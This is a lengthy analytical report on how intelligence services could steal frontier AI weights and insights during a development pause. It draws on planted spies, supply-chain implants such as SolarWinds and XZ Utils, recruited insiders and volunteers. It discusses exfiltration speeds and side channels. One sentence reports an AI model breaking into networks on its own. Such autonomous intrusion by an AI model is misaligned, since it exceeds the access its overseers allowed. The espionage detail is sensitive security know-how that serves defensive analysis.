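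Attempts are more common than successes. John Joungwoong Yai, a Los Angeles businessman, planned to get a government job and to place other young Koreans in jobs where they could collect secrets for North Korea. The FBI watched him for seven years before arresting him in 2003, during which he sent his handlers only publicly available information. Edward Buchanan, a US Air Force trainee, offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985, before he had access to any. He meant to start spying as soon as his clearance came through, but military investigators caught him first. His case also shows that people can decide to spy after getting the job but before getting access, so the distinction between planted and turned employees is not always clear.

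The few who succeed can last a long time. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which covers 148 American cases up to 1998, found that the authorities stopped only 7 per cent of recruited spies before they did any damage, compared with almost 40 per cent of volunteers. A professional service chooses and trains its recruits, so they make fewer beginner's mistakes. The 7 per cent figure covers all recruits, so it may overstate how well planted employees do. Shriver, for example, failed even though he had a professional service behind him.

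Herbig finds it somewhat encouraging that the share of spies who kept going for five years or more fell from 37 per cent among those who began before 1980 to 18 per cent among those who began after 1989. Part of that fall is probably an illusion, because the study's coverage ended in 2015 and someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then. The data also leave out long-serving spies who were still undetected, as the Myerses were for three decades.

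Planted employees have been rare, which weakens the claim that a long pause would bring a wave of them. Intelligence services have mostly got their secrets from people who were already inside, and a pause would not force them to change. They might prefer to plant someone, however, if they could not find a suitable insider. In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an older briefing for US security staff, Heuer notes that foreign services have great difficulty finding one of the few cleared employees willing to betray their country. A service that plants someone avoids that search because it knows where the person's loyalty lies before they apply for the job. Planting an employee takes time, which a long pause would provide.

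### What a pause does to hiring

The most obvious obstacle is a hiring freeze, which a company might well impose if it had no new models to build. A freeze would keep new planted employees out, but an intelligence service could use the time to prepare. If finding and training an agent takes a year, as it did with Montes, a service that starts looking on the day a one-year freeze begins loses no time. Only a freeze that lasted well beyond a year would delay the operation. If it lasted for the whole pause, the only insiders the service could use would be people the company already employed.

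A complete hiring freeze seems unlikely. OpenAI's staff kept working on safeguards during its 2026 halt, and a company in a pause like Plan A's would want more safety researchers, and more security staff to guard its existing models. Those jobs are unusually close to the weights, because researchers who study a model's internals need fuller access than people who build products with it, and security engineers run the systems meant to keep everyone else out. A pause could therefore close hundreds of ordinary engineering jobs to a spy while leaving open, or even adding to, the few dozen that would be most useful for espionage.

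A spy who cannot get into one organisation can try another, as Shriver did when he applied to the CIA after failing to get into the State Department. In a one-sided pause, rival developers would still be hiring and improving their models. An agreed pause that froze recruitment everywhere would leave a rejected applicant with fewer places to try.

High staff turnover can stop a planted employee from staying the five years it might take to gain access, but only if the company decides who leaves. Most people who leave a job choose to, and a planted employee has good reason to stay. Each colleague who resigns makes the spy a little more senior and perhaps creates a vacancy to apply for. If a paused developer dismissed 15 per cent of its researchers every year without regard to seniority, a planted employee would have an 85 per cent chance of keeping the job through the first year but only a 44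 per cent chance of keeping it for five. If the developer kept its longest-serving people instead, an agent who had joined early would be fairly safe.

A planted employee's last step, from an ordinary job to the secret itself, is harder when few people are allowed access. Some developers have begun to restrict access physically. Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" inside OpenAI's offices, and a building for Meta's most advanced AI team that other employees cannot enter. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

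Even a small group with access to a company's weights needs replacements. If the group has 20 people and one in ten leaves each year, a six-month pause would bring one vacancy on average, and a five-year pause would bring ten. A planted employee who was passed over the first time would have several more chances in the longer pause, with a better record each time. This is the strongest way that planted employees support the claim, because the number of chances depends on the length of the pause and not merely on the company's continued existence. A company at full speed would have vacancies too, but the job a spy had spent three years working toward might no longer be the one that mattered.

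The company could respond by filling such vacancies only with people who had joined before anyone expected a pause, or by not filling them at all. Either policy would keep agents sent in response to the pause out of those jobs, but neither would remove an agent who had been at the company for years. Promoting only longtime employees would improve that agent's chances of getting one of the jobs.

Small circles do less to protect algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that limiting what staff can tell each other disrupts research more than guarding weights does. And if a developer paused tomorrow, everyone who had worked on its existing insights would already know them. A new safety researcher might learn the most useful ones in the first few months, just from being taught how the company's models work.

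## Implants in hardware and software: from design to first use

An implant avoids the wait to be hired or promoted that delays most planted employees. Its delays come earlier, while an intelligence service builds the device or writes the code and then gets it into something the target will buy, receive or download.

### Where an implant can enter

| Stage | What the service needs | What sets the wait |
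|---|---|---|
| Design | Influence over the maker's engineers or owner | The development cycle, then the time until the target buys the product |
| Manufacture | A cooperative or deceived factory, or a front company | Production and delivery |
| Shipping | A finished implant and a short time alone with the goods | Building the implant beforehand, then the next delivery |
| Installation | People among the builders or fitters | The construction schedule |
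| Maintenance | Control of the spare parts or the repairer | The next fault or upgrade |
| Software updates | Access to the supplier's code | Getting in unnoticed, then the next release |

The earlier an implant enters a product, the longer it usually takes to reach the target and the more customers it affects. A flaw in a design can end up in every unit sold, but it reaches the target only after the maker finishes the product and the target buys it. A device that a spy adds to a crate in transit can be in place within days, but it reaches only one customer, and the spy has to know which crate to open. An implant in a software update spreads quickly and widely, because the supplier sends the same file to thousands of customers, who install it themselves.

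A service may also have already done the slow work of developing an implant for a common make of server. Its lead time against a new target may then be no longer than the wait for the next delivery of those servers.

### Bugs in trusted machines

Soviet intelligence hid bugs in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. Each bug sat inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, sensed each letter typed and sent it by radio to a nearby listening post. The first bugged typewriter went to Moscow in October 1976, according to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA). An NSA technician found the first bug on 23 July 1984, almost eight years later.

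No public record shows when the Soviets began designing the typewriter bug. The work probably took a long time, since the circuits used a kind of memory that NSA engineers had never seen. The engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour, and Soviet intelligence most likely did so while Soviet customs held the typewriters. Once the design was finished, the Soviets only had to wait for the embassy to order more typewriters. They added bugged machines in 1977, 1982 and January 1984, and went through five versions of the bug.

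American inspectors almost found the bugs in 1978. They discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but could not work out what it was for. A technician also examined typewriters that year, but X-rayed only the parts connected with the power supply. The bugs of that time ran on batteries, so the X-rays showed nothing unusual.

A warning from an ally finally exposed the operation. French intelligence had found a similar bug in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983, according to the Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum of cipher equipment. Maneki does not name the ally but writes that the NSA learned of the ally's discovery that August. In the spring of 1984 the NSA replaced about ten tons of embassy equipment and took the old machines home to X-ray. It could buy only 50 of the 250 new typewriters the embassy needed, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive offices first.

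In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and they made sure that most of those countries got machines with weak codes. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) reconstructed the operation from classified CIA and German histories.

The rigging of Crypto's cipher machines grew out of a deal struck over dinner in Washington in 1951, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved. For more than a decade the Americans influenced who got which machine but did not tamper with the designs. That changed in the mid-1960s, when Hagelin needed outside help to move from mechanical parts to electronics. An NSA analyst realised that a circuit could appear to produce random characters while repeating itself often enough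 for the NSA to break the code. In 1967 Crypto launched a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Preparation had taken 16 years from the first agreement, or two years from the idea of rigging the electronics.

The operation then lasted about 50 years, until the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of the scheme, and after his release he took his doubts about the company to the Swiss press. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 who owned the company and used that knowledge to read foreign messages itself, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Many governments never got round to replacing their Crypto machines, even after better encryption became widely available.

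Even a well-placed implant can stop working or never be used. In 1977 the NSA complained that Syria's diplomatic messages had suddenly become unreadable. A Crypto engineer who had visited Damascus to deal with complaints had apparently fixed the weaknesses without permission. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines that yielded no intelligence. Two years later a company representative went to investigate and found them in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

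### Code that arrives as an update

Russia's foreign intelligence service needed far less time to reach the customers of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many US government agencies used to manage their networks. The hackers were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, called this stage "very early recon activities", as quoted in Tucker's *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known* (2021).

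The hackers appear to have used an October 2019 release of Orion to test whether they could alter the product. According to SolarWinds, they began inserting the real back door, a hidden way into customers' networks, on 20 February 2020. Customers started receiving it in March, 14 months after the first known intrusion and about six months after the testing began.

Nearly 18,000 customers received the altered software, but the hackers exploited only a small, valuable group of them, as GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) explains. They removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020. The back door remained secret until FireEye, a security company, detected an intrusion into its own network in November and told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. On 13 December, about nine months after the first altered release, the US government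 ordered its agencies to respond.

The back door had limits that matter for a guarded data centre. Ramakrishna (2021) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that it worked only if Orion had internet access, which the software did not need to run. Even then, the hackers had to take further steps to get past the customer's firewalls and other defences.

Whoever was behind the XZ Utils backdoor took twice as long and spent most of that time doing useful work. XZ Utils is a free compression tool found in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In 2021 it depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by the software engineer Russ Cox, traces the attack to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan appeared on the project's mailing list. Jia Tan's first contribution, on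 29 October, was harmless. Over the following months other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. By the spring of 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

The version with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, 28 months after that first contribution. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He looked for the cause, found the backdoor and disclosed it on 29 March, five weeks after its release. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and nobody has reported a theft that used it. Jia Tan's identity is still unknown.

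Ordinary software development nearly blocked the backdoor before Freund found it. The attack relied on another program, systemd, loading the XZ code on many Linux machines. In late February 2024, a developer with no connection to the attack proposed that systemd stop loading the XZ code by default, which would have cut off the backdoor's route in. This kind of accidental disruption would be less of a risk to an attacker if the target's software stayed the same.

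### Front companies and a disputed chip

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. Most of them belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later confirmed that he had approved the operation.

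Israeli officials and former officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, have told American journalists that the pager plan dated from 2022. Mossad hid explosives in the batteries and used front companies to sell the pagers under a genuine Taiwanese brand. Hezbollah had received about 5,000 of them by early 2024. The radios had been in Lebanon since about 2015, and by the same accounts Israel used them to eavesdrop for nine years. The explosions ended both operations. According to some reports, Israel acted when it did because Hezbollah members had become suspicious of the pagers.

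The pagers Mossad sold to Hezbollah were weapons, but an intelligence service could sell bugged equipment in the same way. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel was tracking its mobile phones. A developer that used a pause to switch to more secure equipment would give an intelligence service a similar opportunity.

The best-known report of a hardware implant in computer servers remains in dispute. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on circuit boards that subcontractors in China made for Supermicro, an American server company. The magazine said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon.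 An investigations firm hired by Supermicro tested the company's boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. The case can't be used to estimate lead times, because nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

| Case | Preparation | Useful life | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter bugs | Unknown | Almost 8 years | An ally's warning, then X-rays |
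| Crypto AG | 2 years from the idea of rigging the electronics; 16 from the first agreement | About 50 years | Leaked histories, after decades of suspicion |
| SolarWinds | 14 months | About 9 months | A victim's investigation of its own network |
| XZ Utils | 28 months | 5 weeks, with no known theft | An engineer who looked into slow logins |
| Pagers (sabotage) | About 2 years | About 7 months | The explosions |

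Excluding the long courtship of Hagelin, the known preparation times run from 14 to 28 months. A service that started on the first day of a five-year pause would have 32 to 46 months left for stealing. For a six-month pause, it would have to start 8 to 22 months beforehand just to be ready by the end. Implants therefore fit the claim about long pauses better than planted employees, most of whom took six years or more to get access.

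The table covers only a few cases, none of them against an AI developer, and it cannot include implants that nobody has found. The cases also predate AI models that can break into networks on their own, as an OpenAI model did in 2026. Such models could shorten the technical work behind an attack like SolarWinds. They would do less to speed up an attack like the one on XZ Utils, where the attacker spent most of the time earning a person's trust. Defenders can use the same models to search code for back doors.

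The implants' useful life varied even more than their preparation time. The typewriter bugs and the Crypto machines worked for years, while the two software back doors lasted weeks or months. Thousands of organisations run the same software and any of them may notice something odd, whereas very few people ever took an embassy typewriter apart.

### What an AI data centre buys, and how often

A data centre's owner buys transformers, generators, cooling plant and cabling when the site is built, and these can stay in place for a decade or more. Companies usually plan to keep servers and the AI chips inside them for about five or six years. Smaller parts such as power supplies, memory and network components fail often, and software changes every week. Harris and Harris point out that maintenance, upgrades and repairs create a constant demand for new parts, so the supply-chain risk continues after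 a data centre opens.

An attacker would have to start work on implants in the large, long-lasting equipment well before the site opens. Harris and Harris report that many critical components have waiting lists of several years and that construction can take well over a year. They also write that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that an attacker could use for sabotage. But a transformer stores no secrets, so an intelligence service trying to steal a model would mainly use it to hide a sensor.

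Chips take longer still. In April 2025, according to Harris and Harris, designers were already finalising the AI chips that would fill data centres in 2026 and later, and the design cycle takes years. Manufacturing then takes several months, followed by packaging (joining the processor to its memory), assembly into servers and delivery. A service that wanted to put a flaw into the design might wait three years or more before the chip was running in a data centre. That would fit into a five-year pause, but only if the developer were still buying new generations of chips towards the end.

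A faster route is firmware, the built-in software that controls a piece of hardware. Harris and Harris warn that China could compromise a project by hacking the right network and altering the firmware that goes onto finished chips. They are especially worried about the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and memory. It keeps working when the rest of the server is off and has access to the server's most basic functions. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these chips, so one successful operation against it could reach a large share of the world's servers.

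Harris and Harris present this as a weakness but give no case of anyone exploiting it in an AI data centre. Redactions also hide many of the technical details an outsider would need to check their account. Their general point about dependence is easier to verify, because the makers of most components are publicly known.

They write that inspecting equipment when it arrives would help but would not be enough against a state that controls large parts of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to final installation. Moving the critical supply chains to the United States or its allies would take years.

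### Pauses with and without new equipment

If a paused developer bought no new equipment, an intelligence service that began a hardware operation after the pause started could not deliver an implant in a purchase, but it might find another way. In August 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the State Department found a microphone inside.

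A complete freeze would be hard to maintain for five years, because parts break. Suppose a service has doctored one in every 200 of the spare circuit boards on sale for a certain server, and a data centre buys 200 of them a year. The chance of receiving at least one doctored board is 39 per cent in a six-month pause and more than 99 per cent in a five-year pause. The board would still have to pass inspection and end up in a useful machine, but a long pause gives the service many more chances. A developer could avoid most of this risk by stocking up on spares before the pause, if it had enough warning and the spares were clean.

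A freeze would also leave older implants in place. The typewriter bugs lasted so long partly because the machines stayed in use, and the NSA found them only after taking the equipment away. A developer that replaced its servers during a pause would give spies a new chance to plant an implant, but it might also remove one that had been there for years. Replacement helps the developer only if the new equipment is more likely to be clean than the old. New machines from a carefully supervised factory could be safer than old ones bought in a hurry during the race.

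Plan A would let computing capacity keep growing, so new equipment would arrive every year. If capacity grew by 30 per cent a year, an invented figure, 73 per cent of the capacity at the end of a five-year pause would have been installed during it. For a six-month pause, the share would be 12 per cent. Many of the new machines would presumably run copies of the best permitted model, so an implant in any of those machines could reach the model's weights.

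The move to licensed data centres would give spies another opening, among the builders and suppliers. In 1979 the United States began a new office building for its Moscow embassy, which it eventually rejected because the building was so full of listening devices. A developer that followed RAND's strict supplier rules for its top security level would reduce this risk, but would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

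A company keeps receiving new software even when it buys no hardware. Neither SolarWinds' customers nor the users of XZ Utils had to order anything new to receive a back door. A former government hacker told Harris and Harris that software libraries used by the leading laboratories had been compromised several times. A ban on new equipment would therefore do little against an operation like SolarWinds, which could start from nothing after the pause began and deliver its back door 14 months later. A developer could refuse software updates during a pause, but it would then also miss fixes for newly discovered flaws.

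### Passwords, insights and terabytes

An implant that relies on a hidden radio or a small flow of disguised network traffic may be far too slow to send a model of several terabytes out of a data centre. The table shows how long it would take to send three kinds of secret without interruption.

| Speed of the hidden channel | Encryption key (256 bits) | Ten-minute conversation, as text | One terabyte of weights |
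|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | About a minute | About 250 years |
| 1 million bits a second | Almost instant | Less than a second | 93 days |
| 1 billion bits a second | Almost instant | Almost instant | 2 hours |

Even the slowest channel in the table could carry insights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic insight might let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A bug in a meeting room, which needs no access to the servers, might therefore be more useful than one in the data centre.

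A slow channel could also carry a password or an encryption key, which might unlock the weights for someone who had another way to reach them. Attackers used the SolarWinds back door in roughly this way, as a first step towards other systems. On an isolated network, the thief would still need another way to get the weights out, perhaps through an employee. An operation that depends on both an implant and an insider takes as long as the slower of the two.

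Some implants may pick up secrets from signals that equipment gives off by accident, such as radio waves, sound or changes in power use. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can extract model weights this way under certain conditions, although the usual view is that the signals are too faint for that and could at most reveal keys or similar details. They saw a demonstration in which power consumption alone revealed the architecture of a small AI model. This is weak evidence that anyone could steal a frontier model the same way, because an architecture contains far less information than the weights.

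A long pause could make a slow channel more useful. Sending one terabyte in six months takes a steady 507,000 bits a second. Sending it over five years takes only 51,000, about the speed of a home modem in the late 1990s, and compression would lower both figures. If AI development continued at full speed, the model would probably be out of date before a five-year transfer finished. In a pause, the implant could keep sending the same file for years, but security staff would have just as long to notice the traffic, and the transfer would stop if a technician replaced the part containing the implant.

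## Cultivated sources and volunteers: from first contact to first secret

An intelligence service that wins over someone already inside a company avoids the hiring process that delays a planted employee and the engineering that delays an implant, but it has to persuade that person. In four well-documented cases, persuasion took ten months or less, so it is doubtful how far cultivation counts as slow espionage. Volunteers can be even quicker because they need no persuading.

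### The steps of a recruitment

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in 2013 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the six steps that CIA officers learn to follow. An officer first spots someone who might have information that analysts or policymakers want. The officer then assesses whether the person really has access and what might move them to share it. Next, the officer develops a relationship and watches how the person responds to small requests. The officer recruits the person only after that. Training and handling follow, with regular meetings, until the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends contact.

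Burkett gives no typical length for any of these steps. The slow part seems to be developing the relationship, as the officer goes from associate to friend to confidant. Early requests can be trivial, and Burkett's example is an internal telephone directory. People like to act consistently, so someone who has handed over one harmless item will find it easier to hand over the next. A source may therefore give away a first secret well before they think of themselves as a spy.

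CIA officers traditionally sum up the motives they look for as money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego, and they think of money first. In an earlier edition of Herbig's study, which Burkett cites, 47 per cent of the Americans who spied during the first three decades after 1947 said they did it for money, as did 74 per cent of those exposed in the 1980s. CIA training discourages blackmail because coerced agents are resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment.

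Burkett thinks the traditional list of motives is too simple. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s, needed money to support a wife and a mistress, but his CIA handler also reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Burkett would rather train officers in the psychology of persuasion, such as people's tendency to return favours and to trust those who resemble them. Much of the research behind this advice concerns ordinary requests, so it is indirect evidence about why someone would risk prison.

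Leading AI developers pay their researchers very well, so money is probably a weaker lure than it was for government employees. High pay would not protect a company from someone with large debts or a grievance.

### Four recruitments with dates

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, had been pursuing aviation specialists since at least December 2013, according to US prosecutors. In March 2017, a university contact of his invited an engineer at GE Aviation, the American jet engine maker, to give a talk in China. The engineer gave the talk in June. Xu used a false name, claimed to work for a science association, and paid the engineer's travel costs and a fee.

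The FBI had stepped in the previous autumn, and by January 2018 the engineer was cooperating with it. When Xu asked for design information that month, the engineer sent a two-page company document that GE had approved. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. Belgian police arrested Xu in April after he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. China called the case a fabrication.

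Saudi Arabia got results faster at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, had been in touch with a senior Saudi official since mid-2014. The official gave him a luxury watch in London that December. Within about a week, Abouammo was looking up the private details of an anonymous critic of the Saudi royal family. His lawyers argued that he had only been doing his job, but a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes.

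Prosecutors allege that the same official also recruited Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, through an intermediary in early 2015. Alzabarah and the official met in Washington that May. According to the charges, Alzabarah began searching users' private data within about a week and looked up more than 6,000 accounts in six months. When Twitter confronted him in December, he said he had acted out of curiosity. He left for Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

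Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was behind on his mortgage, heard from a supposed recruiter on LinkedIn in February 2017. The recruiter introduced him to people who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank and wanted a consultant. He visited them in March and April and came home with a phone set up for secret messages. By early May he had used it to send classified material. Mallory told the CIA about the contact himself and said he had been trying to expose Chinese intelligence officers. When he demonstrated the phone to the FBI, messages he thought were hidden appeared on the screen. A jury convicted him in 2018, and he too received 20 years.

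| Source | Working for | First contact | First secret | Time taken | What exposed the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Aviation engineer | China | March 2017 | January 2018, under FBI control | 10 months | The FBI approached the engineer, who cooperated |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Saudi Arabia | Mid-2014 | December 2014 | About 6 months | FBI investigation |
| Ali Alzabarah (alleged) | Saudi Arabia | Early 2015 | May 2015 | A few months | Reportedly, a warning to Twitter from Western intelligence |
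| Kevin Mallory | China | February 2017 | By early May 2017 | Under 3 months | Messages on his own phone |

All four operations took less than a year to go from first contact to first secret, so none was a long-lead operation once the service had made contact. Three could have started on the first day of a six-month pause and produced something before it ended, though Abouammo's would have been close. Xu's would have had to start about four months before the pause.

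These figures probably make cultivation look quicker than it is. They start at first contact, because spotting and assessing a source leaves few traces in court records. Xu had been at work for more than three years before anyone invited the GE engineer to China, and he already had a university willing to send the invitation. Hasty operations are also overrepresented among prosecuted cases, because a patient service is harder to catch.

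The first secrets, a two-page document and some users' private details, were also modest compared with the weights of a frontier model. Few employees can copy the weights, so an intelligence service would have to find one of them and earn enough trust to ask for something that nobody could mistake for a favour, which might well take years. Ordinary engineers who know useful techniques are much easier targets, and a service can approach dozens at once. If most refuse, the service loses little time, but any of them might report the approach.

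In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says that an approach rarely begins with a request for company secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, so at first the target has little to report.

### Insights that leave in conversation

A person can also give away a secret without being recruited. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six methods of attack to RAND's list for model weights, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking. One of the six is elicitation, in which a spy steers a seemingly innocent conversation until the other person reveals something sensitive. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A spy could get a first secret within one evening, for example at a conference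 dinner.

Former employees are another of the six. They leave with what they know, and many may not realise that some of it is proprietary. RAND's experts thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit them. Mallory had left government service years before China approached him. A developer that laid off researchers at the start of a pause would create more former employees within weeks.

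A source cannot leak model weights just by talking, since they have to copy a file or help someone else reach it. But an insight's value has little to do with how hard it is to pass on. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Other insights are harder to convey. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a rival who heard only a summary would have to work out the rest. A source who can answer follow-up questions for months is then worth more than one careless conversation, so an intelligence service has a reason to cultivate someone slowly even when the first secret comes quickly.

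RAND also lists seduction. Intelligence services have sought long romantic or sexual relationships because these give them continuing access to someone who knows secrets. Frontier AI research is a small field that offers many chances to meet such people. The historical evidence comes from espionage in general, and RAND cites no case at an AI developer.

### The Nvidia affair

An allegation of this kind emerged in the AI industry in autumn 2026. It concerns Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Alice Huang, who is not related to him and was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips.

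The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that US intelligence agencies had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information directly to Beijing. Ma cites reports that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited her. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports only that US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nobody has proved any of this in court.

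Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December, "I did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy" (quoted in Bomey and Curi, 2026, *Jensen Huang testimony*). He added that the US government had never warned him about her. China has denied trying to ensnare him. Megaspeed, which US authorities are investigating over chip smuggling, denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia said early in its own inquiry that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Huang was out of his job for about 11 days before the board reinstated him on 23 November. The board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. That finding does not settle whether Alice Huang worked for China, and the board reached it under pressure from President Trump, investors and employees.

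The relationship was long by the standards of the court cases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang testified to "sporadic" communication from late 2023 until a few months before his interview with congressional investigators on 1 December 2026. He told the Senate that the affair began in late 2024 and ended in early 2026, "something like that". By his account, the affair began about a year after first contact and continued for months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

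The committee's Republican majority wrote in the same summary that Alice Huang had unmonitored access, at least once, to a phone and computer of his in China that held confidential business information. Three days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) said only that she "could have had access" to his devices. Neither version establishes that she took anything.

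Even if the US officials are right, the lead time in this case can't be compared with the others, because the public does not know when China recruited her, whether it sent her to Huang or exploited an existing relationship, or when she first passed on anything useful. The dates suggest that a relationship with a senior executive can last for years before anyone ends it. O'Neill told *Fortune* that by the time security staff raise concerns, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen.

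### Volunteers in the wartime bomb project

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British atomic bomb project in May 1941. By August, according to Soviet records, he had met a Soviet military intelligence officer in London. Fuchs had arranged the meeting himself through a fellow communist. He said in his 1950 confession that he decided to inform the Soviet Union once he learned what the work was for. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and he had come to believe that the Western Allies were deliberately letting the two countries fight to the death.

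Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in January 1944. That October he took leave in New York, where he and a friend looked for a Soviet representative who would listen. Hall handed over a report on the laboratory and named its leading scientists. He explained in 1997 that he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons. US prosecutors never charged him, because the main evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret.

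Fuchs took about three months from gaining access to making contact, and Hall took nine months to pass his first secrets. No Soviet officer spent that time persuading either of them. Employees of a paused developer would already have access when the pause began, so one who decided to help a foreign government could do so within days. These cases are the strongest evidence that even a brief pause is vulnerable to human sources.

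A pause might also let a volunteer give away more at once. Fuchs did not hand over his detailed description of the plutonium bomb until June 1945, almost four years after his first meeting, because the design did not exist before then. A developer that pauses has already built its best model and worked out how to train it.

Cultivation can also begin with the first delivery. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985, intending to make a single $50,000 sale to avoid bankruptcy. Burkett recounts that the KGB officer Victor Cherkashin paid him, then told him that his safety was the KGB's main concern and that it could protect him only if it knew who might betray him to the CIA. Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union and went on spying for nine years. A long pause would give an intelligence service time for this kind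 of handling, though Ames had delivered his first secrets before the handling began.

A pause could create volunteers. Hall acted on a political judgement about who should have the bomb, and some AI researchers will hold equally strong views about a pause. A researcher who thought it was a disastrous mistake might pass the work to a country that was still developing AI. Another who feared that one country would dominate AI might find an agreed pause reassuring and keep the work secret. Nobody has evidence on which reaction would be more common.

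Volunteers are rare, so the length of a pause still matters. Suppose each insider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of volunteering in any year, a rate invented for illustration. If 2,000 people know a developer's main insights, the chance of at least one volunteer is about 10 per cent in a six-month pause and 63 per cent in a five-year one, or higher if more people learn the insights. If only 50 people can copy the weights, the chances fall to about 0.25 and 2.5 per cent. The longer pause is more dangerous in both cases because it gives more people time to change their minds, a process that a foreign service cannot schedule or hurry.

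Many volunteers also fail before they do any damage, because amateurs tend to make mistakes when contacting a foreign service or handing over documents. Someone offering an AI insight would still have to make contact, but might have no documents to copy or carry.

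## Whether slow operations are already in place

Kendall Myers needed seven years to reach American secrets, so an agent like him could exploit a six-month pause only if his handlers had started long beforehand. Several people who have worked in or around AI companies believe that foreign intelligence services already have agents there. If those agents are close to the weights or the best insights, a short pause may be nearly as dangerous as a long one.

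The public evidence consists of one conviction, one criminal charge that has not reached trial, and several confident statements. Neither prosecution has accused a foreign service of placing the defendant in the company.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year copying confidential documents to a personal account. He took more than 2,000 pages of secrets about the machines on which Google trains its models: its own AI chips, its systems built from other makers' chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The case did not involve model weights.

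About three weeks after Ding began copying, the head of a young Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer. Ding spent several months in China helping the company raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company there, and he told potential investors that he could reproduce and improve on Google's computing platform.

Google caught Ding only after he copied more files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had kept nothing. Later that month, the company learned that he had pitched his start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier copying, which had begun about 19 months before. Google also found that while Ding was in China, a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office door.

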